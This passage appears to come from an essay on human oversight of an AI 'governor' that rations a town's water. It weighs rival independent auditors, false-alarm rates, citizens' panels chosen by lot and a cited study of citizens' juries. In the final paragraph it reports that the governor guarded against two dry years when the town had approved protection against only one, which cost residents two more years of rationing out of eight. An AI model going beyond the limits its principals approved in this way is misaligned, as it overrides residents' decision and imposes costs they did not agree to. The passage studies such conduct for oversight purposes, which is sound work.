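The same reasoning supports having more than one human auditor, as long as they work independently. Rost cites a tradition in political theory that favours several overlapping authorities because they provide redundancy and room to experiment. An auditor who knows a rival will examine the same records also has more reason to be careful.

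Rivalry between auditors doesn't help if both depend on the governor's gauge, so at least one should take her own measurements. Rivalry can even do harm if the vendor chooses between them, because they will then compete to be lenient. The town could instead let the council appoint one auditor and the district that has lost the most water appoint the other. But if the governor's reasoning is incomprehensible, all the auditors may fail together, as Rost argues about checks in general.

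More auditors also raise more false alarms. If two auditors each wrongly report a fault in 5% of sound orders, and they make their mistakes independently, at least one of them will wrongly report a fault in about 10% of sound orders. One auditor's report could therefore be enough to force a public hearing, but blocking the order would require stronger evidence.

If a panel of residents were chosen by lot, nobody could bribe or befriend its members in advance, because nobody would know who they would be. Most of them couldn't inspect a neural network, but they could choose the auditors, decide what to investigate, question the experts and publish the answers. They would depend heavily on whoever briefed them, so rival auditors should be able to address them.

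Panels of citizens can reach considered views on technical systems. Two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members, spent five days on the choice between accurate AI and explainable AI (van der Veer et al., 2021). The jurors favoured accuracy in the healthcare examples, which were diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but in recruitment and criminal justice they gave at least as much weight to explanation as to accuracy.

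A small panel can still overlook a minority. If the governor treats 40 of the town's 1,000 households unfairly, a panel drawn from 12 households has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them. A panel of 50 would have about an 87% chance, but would find it harder to question anyone closely. The town could instead keep the panel small and reserve a few seats for households that have recently lost their water.

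The panel could also consider the hydrologist's finding from the log that the governor was guarding against two dry years in a row when the town had approved protection against only one. She can tell the panel that the chance of two dry years in a row is 0.09 and that the extra protection meant rationing in two more years out of eight. Her expertise gives her no special authority on whether that protection is worth two summers without gardens.
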